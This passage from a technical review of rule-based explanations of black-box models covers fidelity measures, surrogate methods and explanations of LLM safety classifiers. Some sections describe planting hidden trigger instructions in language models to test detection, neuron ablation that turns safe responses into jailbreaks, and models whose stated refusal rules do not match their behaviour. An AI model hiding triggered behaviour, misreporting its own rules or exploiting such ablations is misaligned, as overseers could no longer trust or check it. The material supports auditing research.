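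MUSE removes or swaps rules as long as this improves its score. The search is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score, but large constants make this guarantee as uninformative as the one for the 2016 rule sets. If several rules apply to a case, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the black box most often. If no rule applies, it assigns the class that the black box most often gives to such cases.

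A user can also choose which features define the groups. A doctor who wants to know how a model treats smokers and people who exercise can enter smoking and exercise, and MUSE then considers only outer conditions that use those features. The penalty for repeating features makes the inner rules less likely to use them again. A simpler approach makes one group for every combination of the chosen features and learns rules separately in each. Over 100 trials with randomly chosen features, MUSE matched the fidelity of that approach with 22% fewer rules than single-level sets and 38% fewer than lists.

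### What MUSE achieved on the depression data

The main test used a five-layer neural network and the records of about 33,000 people, some of them diagnosed with depression. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule. Three alternatives needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well: the 2016 rule sets, Bayesian rule lists and a version of LIME that fits a separate simple model around each of several chosen cases. For a given number of rules, however, the 2016 sets did about as well as MUSE, so MUSE's advantage was that its rules were shorter.

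The average of ten conditions per rule can exceed the limit of seven because it counts both outer and inner conditions. The BETA paper reports a fidelity of about 85% at the same length, for what looks like the same experiment, and neither paper explains the difference. Between 95% and 98% of cases met at least one rule, and 1–2% met several. These figures partly reflect the tuning, which required at least 95% coverage and allowed at most 5% of cases to meet several rules.

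The researchers then showed 33 people one kind of explanation each and asked them five questions about what it implied, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classed as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with explanations customised to each question, so a question about smoking came with groups defined by smoking.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
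|---|---|---|
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Single-level rule set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

If the 33 people split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and the lower three percentages correspond to about 52, 49 and 46 correct answers. Differences of three to six answers could be due to chance. The times are better evidence, since readers of the list took more than twice as long as readers of MUSE. Customisation halved the time again, although this depends on readers knowing in advance which features matter to their question. In a third study, all 12 participants said they preferred MUSE to LIME for such questions, but they did not have to answer any.

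The scores also measure how well people read the explanation, not how well they understood the network. With a fidelity of 80%, someone who reads the rules perfectly will still be wrong about the network's prediction for one patient in five. In their study of 46 graduate students, Bastani and colleagues separately checked whether the explanations gave the same answers as the model. They worked out what the random forest implied for four of their questions about diabetes. The tree gave the right answer to all four, and a rule list to three. The list was also harder to read. 65% of students could tell which patients its first three lines applied to, while 91% correctly answered the matching question about the tree.

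### How to read a fidelity figure

If a black box accepts 900 of 1,000 loan applicants, a rule that predicts acceptance for everyone has a fidelity of 90% but explains nothing about how the black box decides. Any fidelity figure needs to be compared with the fidelity of always predicting the black box's most common output, a baseline that the MUSE paper doesn't provide. A fidelity of 80% would be a small achievement if the network classed 75% of people as healthy, but a much better one if it classed half of them as healthy.

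Two surrogates with equal fidelity can also differ in whom they misdescribe:

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Acceptances matched | Refusals matched | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repay | 90% | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| A | 92% | 880 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 0.46 |
| B | 92% | 830 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 0.65 |

An auditor who wants to know why the lender refuses people should prefer B, because A misses 60 of the 100 refusals. But B also labels 70 accepted applicants as refused, so only 56% of its predicted refusals match the black box's decisions, compared with 67% for A. A report on a surrogate should therefore give, for each class, the share of the black box's decisions that the rules reproduce and the share of the rules' predictions that match the black box.

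Cohen's kappa, in the last column, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (fidelity − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if each refused its usual share of applicants but chose them at random. For surrogate A, which refuses 60 applicants, it is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 85.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* requires an average kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out cases before it accepts a simple rule as a faithful description of a network. It also disables parts of the network that the rule doesn't mention, to exclude rules that match the network's outputs but compute them differently. This test answers Rudin's objection that a surrogate may use different features from the model, but it requires access to the model's internals.

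Burger proposes a score for surrogates that copy probabilities, which compares the surrogate with a constant prediction:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / constant's disagreement).

Disagreement here is the average squared difference from the black box's probability. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate no better than the constant scores 0. For yes/no decisions, the same calculation gives A and B a skill of only 0.2 each, because each removes 20 of the baseline's 100 disagreements. Using probabilities also separates close decisions from clear ones, which ordinary fidelity does not. If a black box gives one borrower a 51% chance of repaying and another 99%, ordinary fidelity treats them alike because the decision is the same for both.

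### Why fidelity changes with the inputs

In the same study, Burger fitted local surrogates around 50 points where a neural network was almost undecided between two classes. Their average skill was 0.742 over the whole area used for each explanation, but only 0.258 close to the point being explained. The overall figure weights each region by the number of inputs it contains, so good agreement on many easy inputs can hide poor agreement on a few hard ones.

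If a global surrogate misdescribes everyone in a group that makes up 2% of patients, its fidelity falls by only two percentage points. Fidelity can also differ between unusual groups. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict house prices in middle-income districts and approximated it with a linear surrogate. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs for districts like those in the training data and for the richest tenth, but 29% for the poorest tenth.

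A surrogate can fail on new inputs even if its fidelity was perfect before. Suppose that in a lender's home town, the people with high incomes are exactly those who live north of the river. A black box that approves applicants who live north of the river and a surrogate that approves those with high incomes will agree about every applicant. If the lender expands to a town where half the people have high incomes and half live north of the river, regardless of income, the models will agree only half the time.

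In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) built explanations of a five-layer network with data from one state, school district or county and tested them on data from another. They also introduced ROPE, a method designed to withstand such changes in the data. To evaluate a rule, ROPE makes slightly altered copies of the cases the rule covers and counts a disagreement if the black box gives any copy a different class from the rule.

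| Task | MUSE | ROPE, one rule set | ROPE, several rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% → 59% | 64% → 61% | 82% → 77% |
| Finishing school on time | 66% → 51% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 71% |
| Diabetes | 79% → 61% | 73% → 69% | 84% → 78% |

The arrows show how fidelity changes from the original place to the new one. All three tasks have two classes, so always predicting the class the network chooses more often would match it at least half the time. MUSE's 51% on the school data is therefore nearly useless as a description of the network in the second district.

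A single ROPE rule set was less faithful than MUSE in the original place but more faithful in the new one. The version with several sets did better in both, but it is harder to use than MUSE, whose groups have headings that anyone can check. It sorts people into clusters and applies the rule set whose cluster centre is nearest, so a reader has to calculate distances to find out which rules apply.

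Anyone who plans to use a surrogate in a new place should measure its fidelity again there. This requires only the black box's outputs, not the true outcomes, so they can do it before any borrower has repaid or defaulted. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends that reports flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) describes a method that updates a surrogate's rules when none of them accounts for a new observation of the black box.

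### Rules from confident itemsets

MUSE builds its rules from combinations that are common in the data, so it can miss a rare feature that nearly always leads to one class. This is a particular problem for text, where the commonest words, such as "the" and "is", say little about the topic. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, select combinations by confidence instead. Confidence is the share of cases with a given combination that the black box assigns to the class in question. (The printed formula gives a ratio that can exceed 1, but the values in the paper's examples behave like shares.)

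The method starts with single features or words and keeps those above a minimum confidence, such as 70%. It joins them into pairs, then larger combinations, and keeps a combination only if it and all its parts pass the same test. To predict the black box's output for a case, it adds up the confidence of every matching combination for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Matching combinations can therefore point to different classes, and the reader can see how strong the evidence for the alternative was. To describe a whole class, the method selects a small set of combinations with a search like the one in MUSE.

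The table gives fidelity for these class descriptions. The LIME column shows the best result among several explanation lengths.

| Data | Confident itemsets | MUSE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.1% | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Reoffending risk | 84.2% | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| Thyroid disease | 82.9% | 80.0% | 83.7% |
| Types of question | 88.7% | 78.0% | 85.7% |
| Film reviews | 85.9% | 77.3% | 84.1% |
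| Spam messages | 88.1% | 76.5% | 84.4% |

The gain over MUSE is one to three points on tabular data and about nine to twelve on text, which fits the argument about common words. Most text messages are not spam, so the 88.1% for spam might be little better than a baseline that always predicts "not spam" if it is the share of all messages. It would be much more impressive as an average over the two classes, which the paper's formula scores separately.

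Because the method sets no minimum number of cases, a word that occurs in only one question can reach 100% confidence by chance. In one of the paper's examples, "saliva" has 100% confidence as a sign that a question is about a substance, but it appears in only 2.9% of the questions in that class.

Twenty researchers and postgraduate students rated explanations of individual predictions on a scale of 1 to 5. Confident itemsets averaged 3.41, LIME 2.83 and MUSE 1.74. The comparison puts MUSE at a disadvantage because it is meant to describe a whole model. Participants only rated the explanations, so the study doesn't show which method best helped them understand the black box.

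### Better rules without more of them

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) studies neural networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. It derives rules for the whole model from explanations that each guarantee a single prediction. On the Cora dataset, 77 rules reached a fidelity of 90.7%, while an earlier method needed 318 rules to reach 78.6%. On PubMed, 31 rules reached 99.9%, while the earlier method reached 69.7% with 153 rules. A shorter rule set therefore does not always have lower fidelity, because the extraction method also matters. However, the global rules lose the guarantee that the individual explanations had, and 77 rules are still too many for most readers to take in as a whole.

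### Regions that are sufficient and necessary

A rule normally says when the black box gives an output, but not when it doesn't. If the black box is the three-line loan list, "if M and not J, default" is right about all 20 borrowers it covers, yet the list refuses eight others. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region of inputs that does both jobs. They score a region by

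share of cases inside it that get the output × share of cases outside it that don't.

They call this causal because the black box's output depends only on its inputs, so running it on chosen inputs shows what those inputs cause. The score describes the model's behaviour and does not explain why borrowers default. In the example, "M and not J" scores 1 × 72/80 = 0.90. "M" alone scores 28/40 × 1 = 0.70, because the list accepts 12 of the 40 borrowers that "M" covers.

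A region unrelated to the output scores at most 0.25, because the output occurs in the same share p of cases inside and outside it, and the score, p × (1 − p), is highest when p is one half. "Always repay" gets no score because it leaves no cases outside. The measure deals with the baseline problem but doesn't replace figures for each class. Of the two surrogates with 92% fidelity, A scores higher on this measure (0.62 against 0.56), but B has the higher kappa.

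The method, SNRE, adjusts the region's boundary and the selection of features by gradient descent until the score stops improving. Chen and colleagues compared it with 17 others on cases that none of them had used for learning. Four of the results are:

| Method | Mushrooms | Late loan payments | Phishing websites | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNRE | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| RRL, a differentiable rule learner | 0.966 | 0.677 | 0.893 | 0.665 |
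| CORELS | 0.268 | 0.559 | 0.442 | 0.296 |
| 2016 rule sets | 0.255 | 0.559 | 0.328 | 0.464 |

On the mushroom data, CORELS and the 2016 sets score about as well as an unrelated region. This is surprising because they were trained to predict the black box's output, and the way the comparison turned their rules into a single region may partly explain it. Also, only SNRE was trained directly on the score that the table reports.

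The boundary of each SNRE region is a quadratic formula, not a rule in the usual sense. The formula can include the square of every selected feature and the product of every pair, so with ten features it has up to 66 coefficients. Chen and colleagues also tried plain ranges for each feature, which are equivalent to an ordinary rule, but these scored lower on both datasets they tested. They argue that a quadratic boundary is still interpretable because one can calculate its centre and main axes, but they did not test this with readers. A loan applicant could check a rule such as "missed a payment and no settled job" without help, but would need a computer to tell which side of a quadratic boundary they were on.

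## Extracting rules from language models

A loan applicant can check whether the rule condition "missed a payment" applies because the lender's records contain that feature. A language model's input and output are text, which does not come divided into features that suit a rule. Anyone describing such a model with rules must first invent the conditions, then find a way to decide whether each holds for a given text.

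### Conditions for text

The easiest conditions to check are whether a text contains particular words. For example, a rule for a safety classifier, a language model that labels requests to a chatbot as harmful or harmless, might be "if the request contains 'weapon', harmful". Anyone can apply this rule, but it also covers "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", which is about a video game, and it misses a request for bomb-making instructions that avoids the word. "Asks for help making a real weapon" is a better condition, but no simple program can check it. In practice another language model checks it, so the explanation of the classifier depends on a second black box.

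The checker's mistakes accumulate. If a rule set has ten such conditions and the checker is right about each one 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right for only about 60% of texts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) also found that models' verdicts on a whole set of rules are inconsistent with their verdicts when they apply each rule separately. Changing the prompt, training the model and amending the rules only partly fixed this.

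When a capable language model checks a rule by applying it, the rule can also have high fidelity while telling a human reader almost nothing. For example, "if the request is dangerous, label it harmful" might have high fidelity because the model applies its own learned criteria for what is dangerous, which the rule doesn't state.

### How GloVE builds its rules

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) introduced GloVE, which describes safety classifiers with invented concepts. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful.

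1. A language model argues for each possible verdict and reduces its arguments to short concepts. Here, "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" support "harmful", while "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry" support "harmless".
2. LIME estimates which words in the request influenced the classifier most. It finds "cut off" for "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" for "harmless".
3. A language model checks each concept against those words and discards any that they don't support. The remaining concepts explain this one verdict: harmful because of the first pair, despite the second.
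4. After doing this for many requests, GloVE groups similar concepts, and a language model suggests labels for each group.
5. FactReasoner, a program that estimates whether one statement implies another, picks the label that the most concepts in the group imply. GloVE replaces those concepts with the label, then repeats steps 4 and 5.
6. Each remaining concept becomes a rule of the form "harmful if X despite Y", where Y lists the opposing concepts that occurred with X. A concept with no opposing concepts becomes "harmful if X".

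Step 3 is a weak test because it shows that a concept fits the influential words but doesn't involve removing the concept from the request and running the classifier again. The classifier might react to "cut off" even in sentences without distressing imagery.

Readers can also misunderstand "despite". A GloVE rule of the form "harmful if X despite Y" applies only if X and at least one of the opposing concepts in Y are present. "Harmful if weapon request despite fictional context" therefore doesn't cover a plain request for a weapon, although most readers would probably take "despite" to mean "even if". Rules can also conflict. If the classifier flags one request about weapons in a game and allows another, GloVE can produce both "harmful if weapons despite fiction" and "harmless if fiction despite weapons".

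Gajcin and colleagues also state a guarantee that a merged label's probability after N rounds exceeds t^N times the sum of the original concepts' probabilities, where t is the minimum strength of implication. This can't be true in general. With t = 0.9 and two concepts that each have a probability of 0.8, the label's probability after one round would exceed 1.44. The bound does hold with the largest probability among the merged concepts in place of the sum, but it weakens with each round. With t = 0.9, t^N falls to 0.35 after ten rounds.

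### Fidelity on two safety classifiers

The researchers tested GloVE on two classifiers, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard, across seven datasets. They compared it with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to influential words. The table gives each method's fidelity.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
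| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE did at least as well as GELPE on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but GELPE matched or beat GloVE on six of the seven datasets for LlamaGuard. Small differences between the methods mean little, because GloVE's fidelity for the same classifiers and datasets differed from these figures by up to nine points in a separate experiment.

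The highest figures are the least informative. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so the rule "always harmful" would match any classifier that flags nearly all of them. GloVE's large leads over GELPE on these two benchmarks for Granite Guardian are mostly due to GELPE's poor results.

On OpenAIMod, GloVE's rules matched 57% of LlamaGuard's verdicts, and always predicting one class would have matched more. Without the FactReasoner check, the rules had a fidelity of 73% but an F1 score of zero, which means that they reproduced none of LlamaGuard's verdicts for one of the two classes. All the agreement came from the other class, so always predicting that class would match at least 73% of the verdicts. With the check, GloVE's rules are still more useful than their fidelity suggests, because their F1 score was 0.67, against 0.28 for GELPE.

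In other cases, fidelity often depended heavily on the FactReasoner check. Removing it lowered fidelity from 88% to 5% for Granite Guardian on AgentHarm and from 77% to 32% for LlamaGuard on SafeRLHF.

The researchers also altered the requests and credited GloVE when its rules stayed accurate. Adding unrelated text before and after the OpenAIMod requests cut Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by four. This difference is a fault if the rules are meant to describe the classifier, because they don't show how easily unrelated text misleads it.

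### The 18-person reader test

Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from their own organisation and showed one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's. Each person predicted the classifier's verdict on ten XSTest requests. Readers of GloVE were right 60% of the time and readers of GELPE 58%, while guessing would score about 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant, and if they were equal in size, it amounts to about two answers out of 90. Participants rated GloVE as more useful (p = 0.04).

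Even someone who applied GloVE's rules exactly as the software does would match Granite Guardian on only about 74% of XSTest requests and LlamaGuard on about 60%. But the researchers concluded that participants struggled to understand the rules, even though they considered the rules highly faithful.

High fidelity therefore did not lead to understanding. One likely reason is that software computes fidelity using a language model's judgement of each concept, while readers have to use their own. People can disagree about whether a question contains "distressing imagery" more easily than about whether a borrower missed a payment. A reader test of such rules should probably also ask people whether each condition holds, to separate disagreement about concepts from confusion about the rules.

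### RuleSHAP: turning text into scores

Rule conditions can also come from scales chosen in advance. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) asked language models to explain topics in climate, health and gender equality. Each model also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, such as how common, controversial or positive it is. Sovrano then measured properties of the explanations, such as length, readability and subjectivity. Ordinary rule learners can then look for patterns such as "if the topic is uncommon and positive, the explanation is long".

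Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, builds on RuleFit, which takes candidate rules from boosted trees and uses a regression to select and weight them. RuleSHAP first runs SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's output. It makes important features more likely to appear in the trees, then chooses the rule weights w that minimise

½ × (sum of squared errors) + α × Σ |w_j| / (ρ_j + ε).

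Here ρ_j is the average importance of the features in rule j, α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For the same weight, doubling the average importance of a rule's features roughly halves its penalty.

Sovrano tested whether RuleSHAP recovers real rules by giving five GPT and Llama models hidden instructions to change their style for certain topics, for example to write several paragraphs about topics that were uncommon and at least moderately positive. The three sets of instructions contained 14 pairs of a trigger and an effect. On average, RuleSHAP ranked the exact trigger first for 8 of the 14, compared with 4.4 for RuleFit and none for a decision tree. It found 72% of the triggers that combined two conditions, but only 40% in the hardest group, where the instructions also depended on whether a score was 1, 3 or 5, which a single range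 can't express.

RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit is smaller if a rule only has to pick out the right topics. Its top rules had a median Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for RuleFit's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The test also avoided the problem of coming up with conditions, because the planted triggers used the same 11 scales that RuleSHAP searched. If a model's behaviour depended on something else, such as whether a topic involved a particular country, the method could find only an indirect sign of it. RuleSHAP also produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, which is too many to read in full, so an auditor would have to rely on the top few.

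### MechaRule: tying rules to neurons

As Rudin objected, rules extracted from a model's outputs can match the model without using the same features. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) tried to connect rules to a model's internal workings in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. Their method, MechaRule, ablates a neuron (one of the numbers that a layer of the network passes on) by replacing it with a baseline value, usually its average.

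1. A language model compares a task's successes and failures and proposes conditions that a program can check, such as "the first number is divisible by 3".
2. RuleSHAP combines these conditions into rules that separate successes from failures.
3. MechaRule ablates neurons and looks for those that change the outcome in at least about 20% of cases, either among the cases that meet a rule or among those that don't.
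4. For each neuron it finds, RuleSHAP learns another rule that predicts when ablating the neuron changes the outcome.

A final rule might read "if the result is between 175 and 200, ablating this neuron makes a correct answer wrong". This explains when the neuron matters to a correct answer, but it doesn't explain when the model answers correctly.

Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so step 3 ablates whole groups and splits only those with a large enough effect. If one neuron in 1,024 matters, repeated halving finds it in 21 tests. The search can miss a neuron when its effect disappears within a group. In comparisons with exhaustive testing, it used 2.1% as many ablations and found 129 of the 133 strongest neurons (97%), but only 791 of 1,198 overall (66%). It was especially poor at finding neurons whose ablation corrects a wrong answer, and found only 11 of 168 for arithmetic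 in Qwen2-7B.

The main experiments tested three models with up to seven billion parameters on arithmetic and jailbreaking, where a prompt is meant to get a harmful answer from the model. A rule counted as good if its Matthews correlation on new cases was at least 0.70.

| Task | Model | Correct answers or successful jailbreaks | Neurons found | Neurons with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
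| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 |
| Jailbreaking | GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 |

Of the 1,749 neurons, 399 had a good rule. The share ranged from 84% for arithmetic in Qwen2-7B to 3% for jailbreaking in GPT-J, so it is often easier to find a neuron that matters than to describe when it matters. The rules from step 2 helped only modestly, since the researchers still found 342 neurons with good rules when they grouped cases by the model's internal activity instead. They found 124 when they used deliberately wrong rules.

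Ablating one of the neurons found was enough to change the outcome for at least 97.6% of correct answers and successful jailbreaks. For GPT-J, this result applies to few of the arithmetic problems, since the model got only 2% of them right. Ablation also turned up to 32.5% of safe responses into jailbreaks, so knowing which neurons to ablate could help an attacker who can alter the model.

Sovrano and colleagues present a neuron's rule as evidence of what triggers the neuron's effect, not as proof that the mechanism follows the rule. Ablation shows that the neuron matters, but the condition in the rule could merely correlate with the real trigger.

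### Rules about retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation systems search for relevant documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. Each document is either present or absent, which provides ready-made conditions for rules. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, look for two kinds of rules. A retention rule lists documents whose presence always leads to a certain kind of answer, whichever of the other documents are present. An omission rule lists documents whose absence has the same effect.

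Suppose a system retrieves three documents about treatments for Long COVID, and its answer recommends an ineffective treatment. To confirm the rule "if document 2 is present, the answer recommends an ineffective treatment", the method runs the model on all four combinations of documents that include document 2. The user decides what counts as ineffective, and a language model can check the answers.

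The search starts with all the documents and gradually removes them. If a combination doesn't give the expected kind of answer, the search skips every smaller combination within it, because none of them can be a retention rule. If there are ten documents and a correct answer needs exactly two of them, the search tests 258 combinations instead of 1,024. These are the 256 that contain both needed documents and the two made by removing just one needed document from the full set.

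In tests on 50 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question is meant to need two documents, finding all the retention rules among ten documents took about 500 runs of the model. Finding the omission rules took about 250, and searching for both together took about 750. Rorseth and colleagues treat ten documents as the practical limit, because each further document doubles the number of combinations. For larger collections, they suggest merging documents into groups and splitting only the groups that appear in a rule.

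They also compared the rules for three commercial models with the rules that HotpotQA's labels imply, using five documents per question. The search found nearly all the expected retention rules, along with many unexpected ones. The models sometimes answered from what they had learned in training, or found the answer in a document that was meant to be irrelevant. For example, one question was whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. According to the labels, a model needs a document about each band, but the release date of an early Beastie Boys song was enough to replace one of those documents.

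These unexpected rules count as errors when compared with the dataset, but they may describe the model correctly. The checker was also reliable here, as an expert who reviewed 100 of its judgements found that 98.9% of the answers it accepted were correct and that it had rejected no correct ones. But comparing a model's answer with a known answer is much easier than deciding whether a request is harmful.

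Unlike most surrogates, these rules have no exceptions among the combinations they cover, as long as the model answers consistently. Taking a majority vote over up to ten answers hardly changed the results. But each rule applies to only one question and one set of documents.

### How much of a model the rules cover

None of these methods describes a whole general-purpose model. GloVE covers safety classifiers, RuleSHAP covers explanations of selected topics, and MechaRule covers one task at a time. In Qwen2-7B, 135 neurons mattered for arithmetic and 120 for jailbreaking, but only nine mattered for both, so rules for one task are a poor guide to another.

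The broadest attempt covers only refusals. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four general-purpose models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful requests, then tested whether they followed them. Behaviour matched the stated rules in 80% of cases for o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama-3.3-70B. The o4-mini figure excludes 13 categories for which the model gave no clear rule. Llama's stated rules required refusal without exception in 36 categories, but it refused only 56% of the original harmful requests and 19% of reworded ones. Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, which counted a substantial answer as complying with the request if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases.

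Asking a model for its rules is therefore easy but unreliable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* avoids self-reports for this reason and infers the policies of human and model annotators from their labels alone.

Other researchers study models that judge answers, such as reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Any quirk in these scores can shape the chatbot. *RewardExplainer* (2026) compares high- and low-scoring answers, proposes a feature that might explain the difference, then adds the feature to answers and removes it to see whether the score changes as expected. GloVE's concepts lack this kind of direct test. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, by Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also find readable concepts that help predict which answers a judge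 prefers. Calderon and colleagues combine theirs in a regression, which produces weights rather than if-then rules.

A rule about a single input is too limited for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) instead learns a diagram of states and transitions from records of an agent's actions. The diagram can show where the agent makes decisions or gets stuck in a loop. The demonstration covers one agent that tests computer systems for security weaknesses.

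*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found that fairly simple rules approximated some features of a language model's attention layers, which combine information from different words. Other features were hard to describe concisely.

*Pando* (2026) tests explanation methods on language models trained to follow known decision rules. The models make yes/no decisions from ten named fields according to randomly generated decision trees. Researchers can check whether a method recovers the fields that matter, even when a model gives no explanation of its decisions or a misleading one. Ordinary language models may not store their policies as trees, so a method that passes this test could still fail on them.

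## Checking a rule set for contradictions, gaps and redundant conditions

A rule set can classify every training case correctly and still contain two rules that give contradictory predictions for the next applicant. Such faults depend only on the text of the rules, so a program can find them without any data. Siala and colleagues express each kind of fault as a logical formula. In the table, Cᵢ is all the conditions of rule i joined with "and", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". B is background knowledge, meaning the constraints that every possible case satisfies.

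| Question | Formula | The answer is yes if the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Do rules i and j overlap? | B ∧ Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ | can be true |
| Can the default rule apply? | B ∧ ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ … (every rule fails) | can be true |
| Is rule i redundant? | B ∧ Cᵢ ∧ (every other rule for the same class fails) | can't be true |
| Is one condition of rule i redundant? | B ∧ (Cᵢ with that condition reversed) ∧ (every other rule for the same class fails) | can't be true |

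A SAT solver looks for yes/no values that make the formula true, or proves that none exist. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) point out in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that solvers also output these values, so the user gets a concrete case on which the rules go wrong. If the formula can't be true, most solvers return a few of its parts that contradict each other.

Without background knowledge, the first check hardly needs a solver because it only compares the conditions of two rules. The check on the default rule is harder because the default applies only when all the other rules fail at once, and each can fail in several ways.

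### A conflict on eight loans

Suppose the lender drafts a policy with the rules "if M and not I, default" and "if J, repay". To see whether they conflict, the solver looks for values that satisfy

M ∧ ¬I ∧ J.

It finds M = yes, J = yes and I = no. Eight of the 100 past borrowers fit this description, and five of them defaulted. The lender can repair the policy in two ways:

- **Narrow the "repay" rule.** Replace it with "if J and not M, repay" and "if J and I, repay". The policy then refuses the eight borrowers and is wrong about three of them. This repair takes two rules because the negation of "M and not I" is an "or".
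- **Narrow the "default" rule.** Change it to "if M, not I and not J, default". The policy then accepts the eight borrowers and is wrong about five of them.

The first repair makes two fewer errors, and the second has fewer conditions. Both remove the conflict, so the lender has to choose between them on other grounds, such as how much a default costs. The lender should also repeat the checks, because narrowing a rule can open a gap. If the only change had been to replace "if J, repay" with "if J and I, repay", no rule would cover the 14 borrowers who have only a settled job.

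A third option is to keep both rules and decide which takes priority. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a program that checks situations against regulations. When rules contradict each other, the program displays them and prompts the user to choose which should prevail. It adds the answer as a temporary rule and submits it to an expert for validation. This is quick, but the printed policy has to include the priority, or readers will still see two contradictory rules.

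### Why impossible cases must be excluded

A solver treats "income below 20,000" and "income above 50,000" as two unrelated yes/no variables. If one rule refuses the first group and another accepts the second, the solver will set both variables to "yes" and report a conflict, even though no one can be in both groups. Stating in the background knowledge that the two variables can't both be "yes" removes this false alarm.

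Siala and colleagues wrote a program that generates such constraints from the values and cut-offs that the rules use for each feature. It doesn't generate links between features, such as the one between employment and salary. Users have to supply those and may not know all of them, so the solver may still report conflicts about people who could not exist. A false constraint can make the solver miss real conflicts. If the lender assumed that nobody with a high income ever missed a payment, the solver would overlook conflicts about the 22 high-income borrowers who did.

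### Finding redundant conditions

The loan policy can also take the form of a decision tree that tests M first, then J, then I. Its four paths give these rules:

1. If not M, repay.
2. If M and not J, default.
3. If M, J and not I, default.
4. If M, J and I, repay.

Reversing J in rule 3 gives "M, not J and not I". Rule 2 already predicts default for these borrowers, so J is redundant and rule 3 can become "if M and not I, default". Similarly, reversing M in rule 4 describes borrowers for whom rule 1 already predicts repayment, so rule 4 can become "if J and I, repay". The policy now has seven conditions instead of nine and makes the same predictions.

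Siala and colleagues call redundancy global when it depends on the other rules. Local redundancy occurs within one rule, as in "income above 50,000 and income above 20,000", where the first condition implies the second. The order of removal can affect which rules remain.

Removing redundant conditions can make rules for the same class overlap. Rules 2 and 3 were disjoint before, but now both cover the ten borrowers who have only a missed payment. The removal can't create a conflict between classes, because the rules for each class together still cover exactly the same cases.

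A simple way to build a rule set without conflicts, gaps or redundant conditions is to learn a tree, write out its paths as rules and remove what is redundant. The set may have more rules than necessary, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, knew of no rigorous rule-set learner that guarantees a set with neither conflicts nor gaps.

### When the rule is a sufficient reason

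A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of the case's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are, and that no longer guarantees it if any value is dropped. A refused borrower needs this to know which facts mattered. For a borrower with a missed payment, a settled job and a low income, rule 3 of the tree lists all three facts as grounds for refusal, as if the settled job counted against the borrower. The shortened rule lists only the missed payment and the low income, which together are a sufficient reason.

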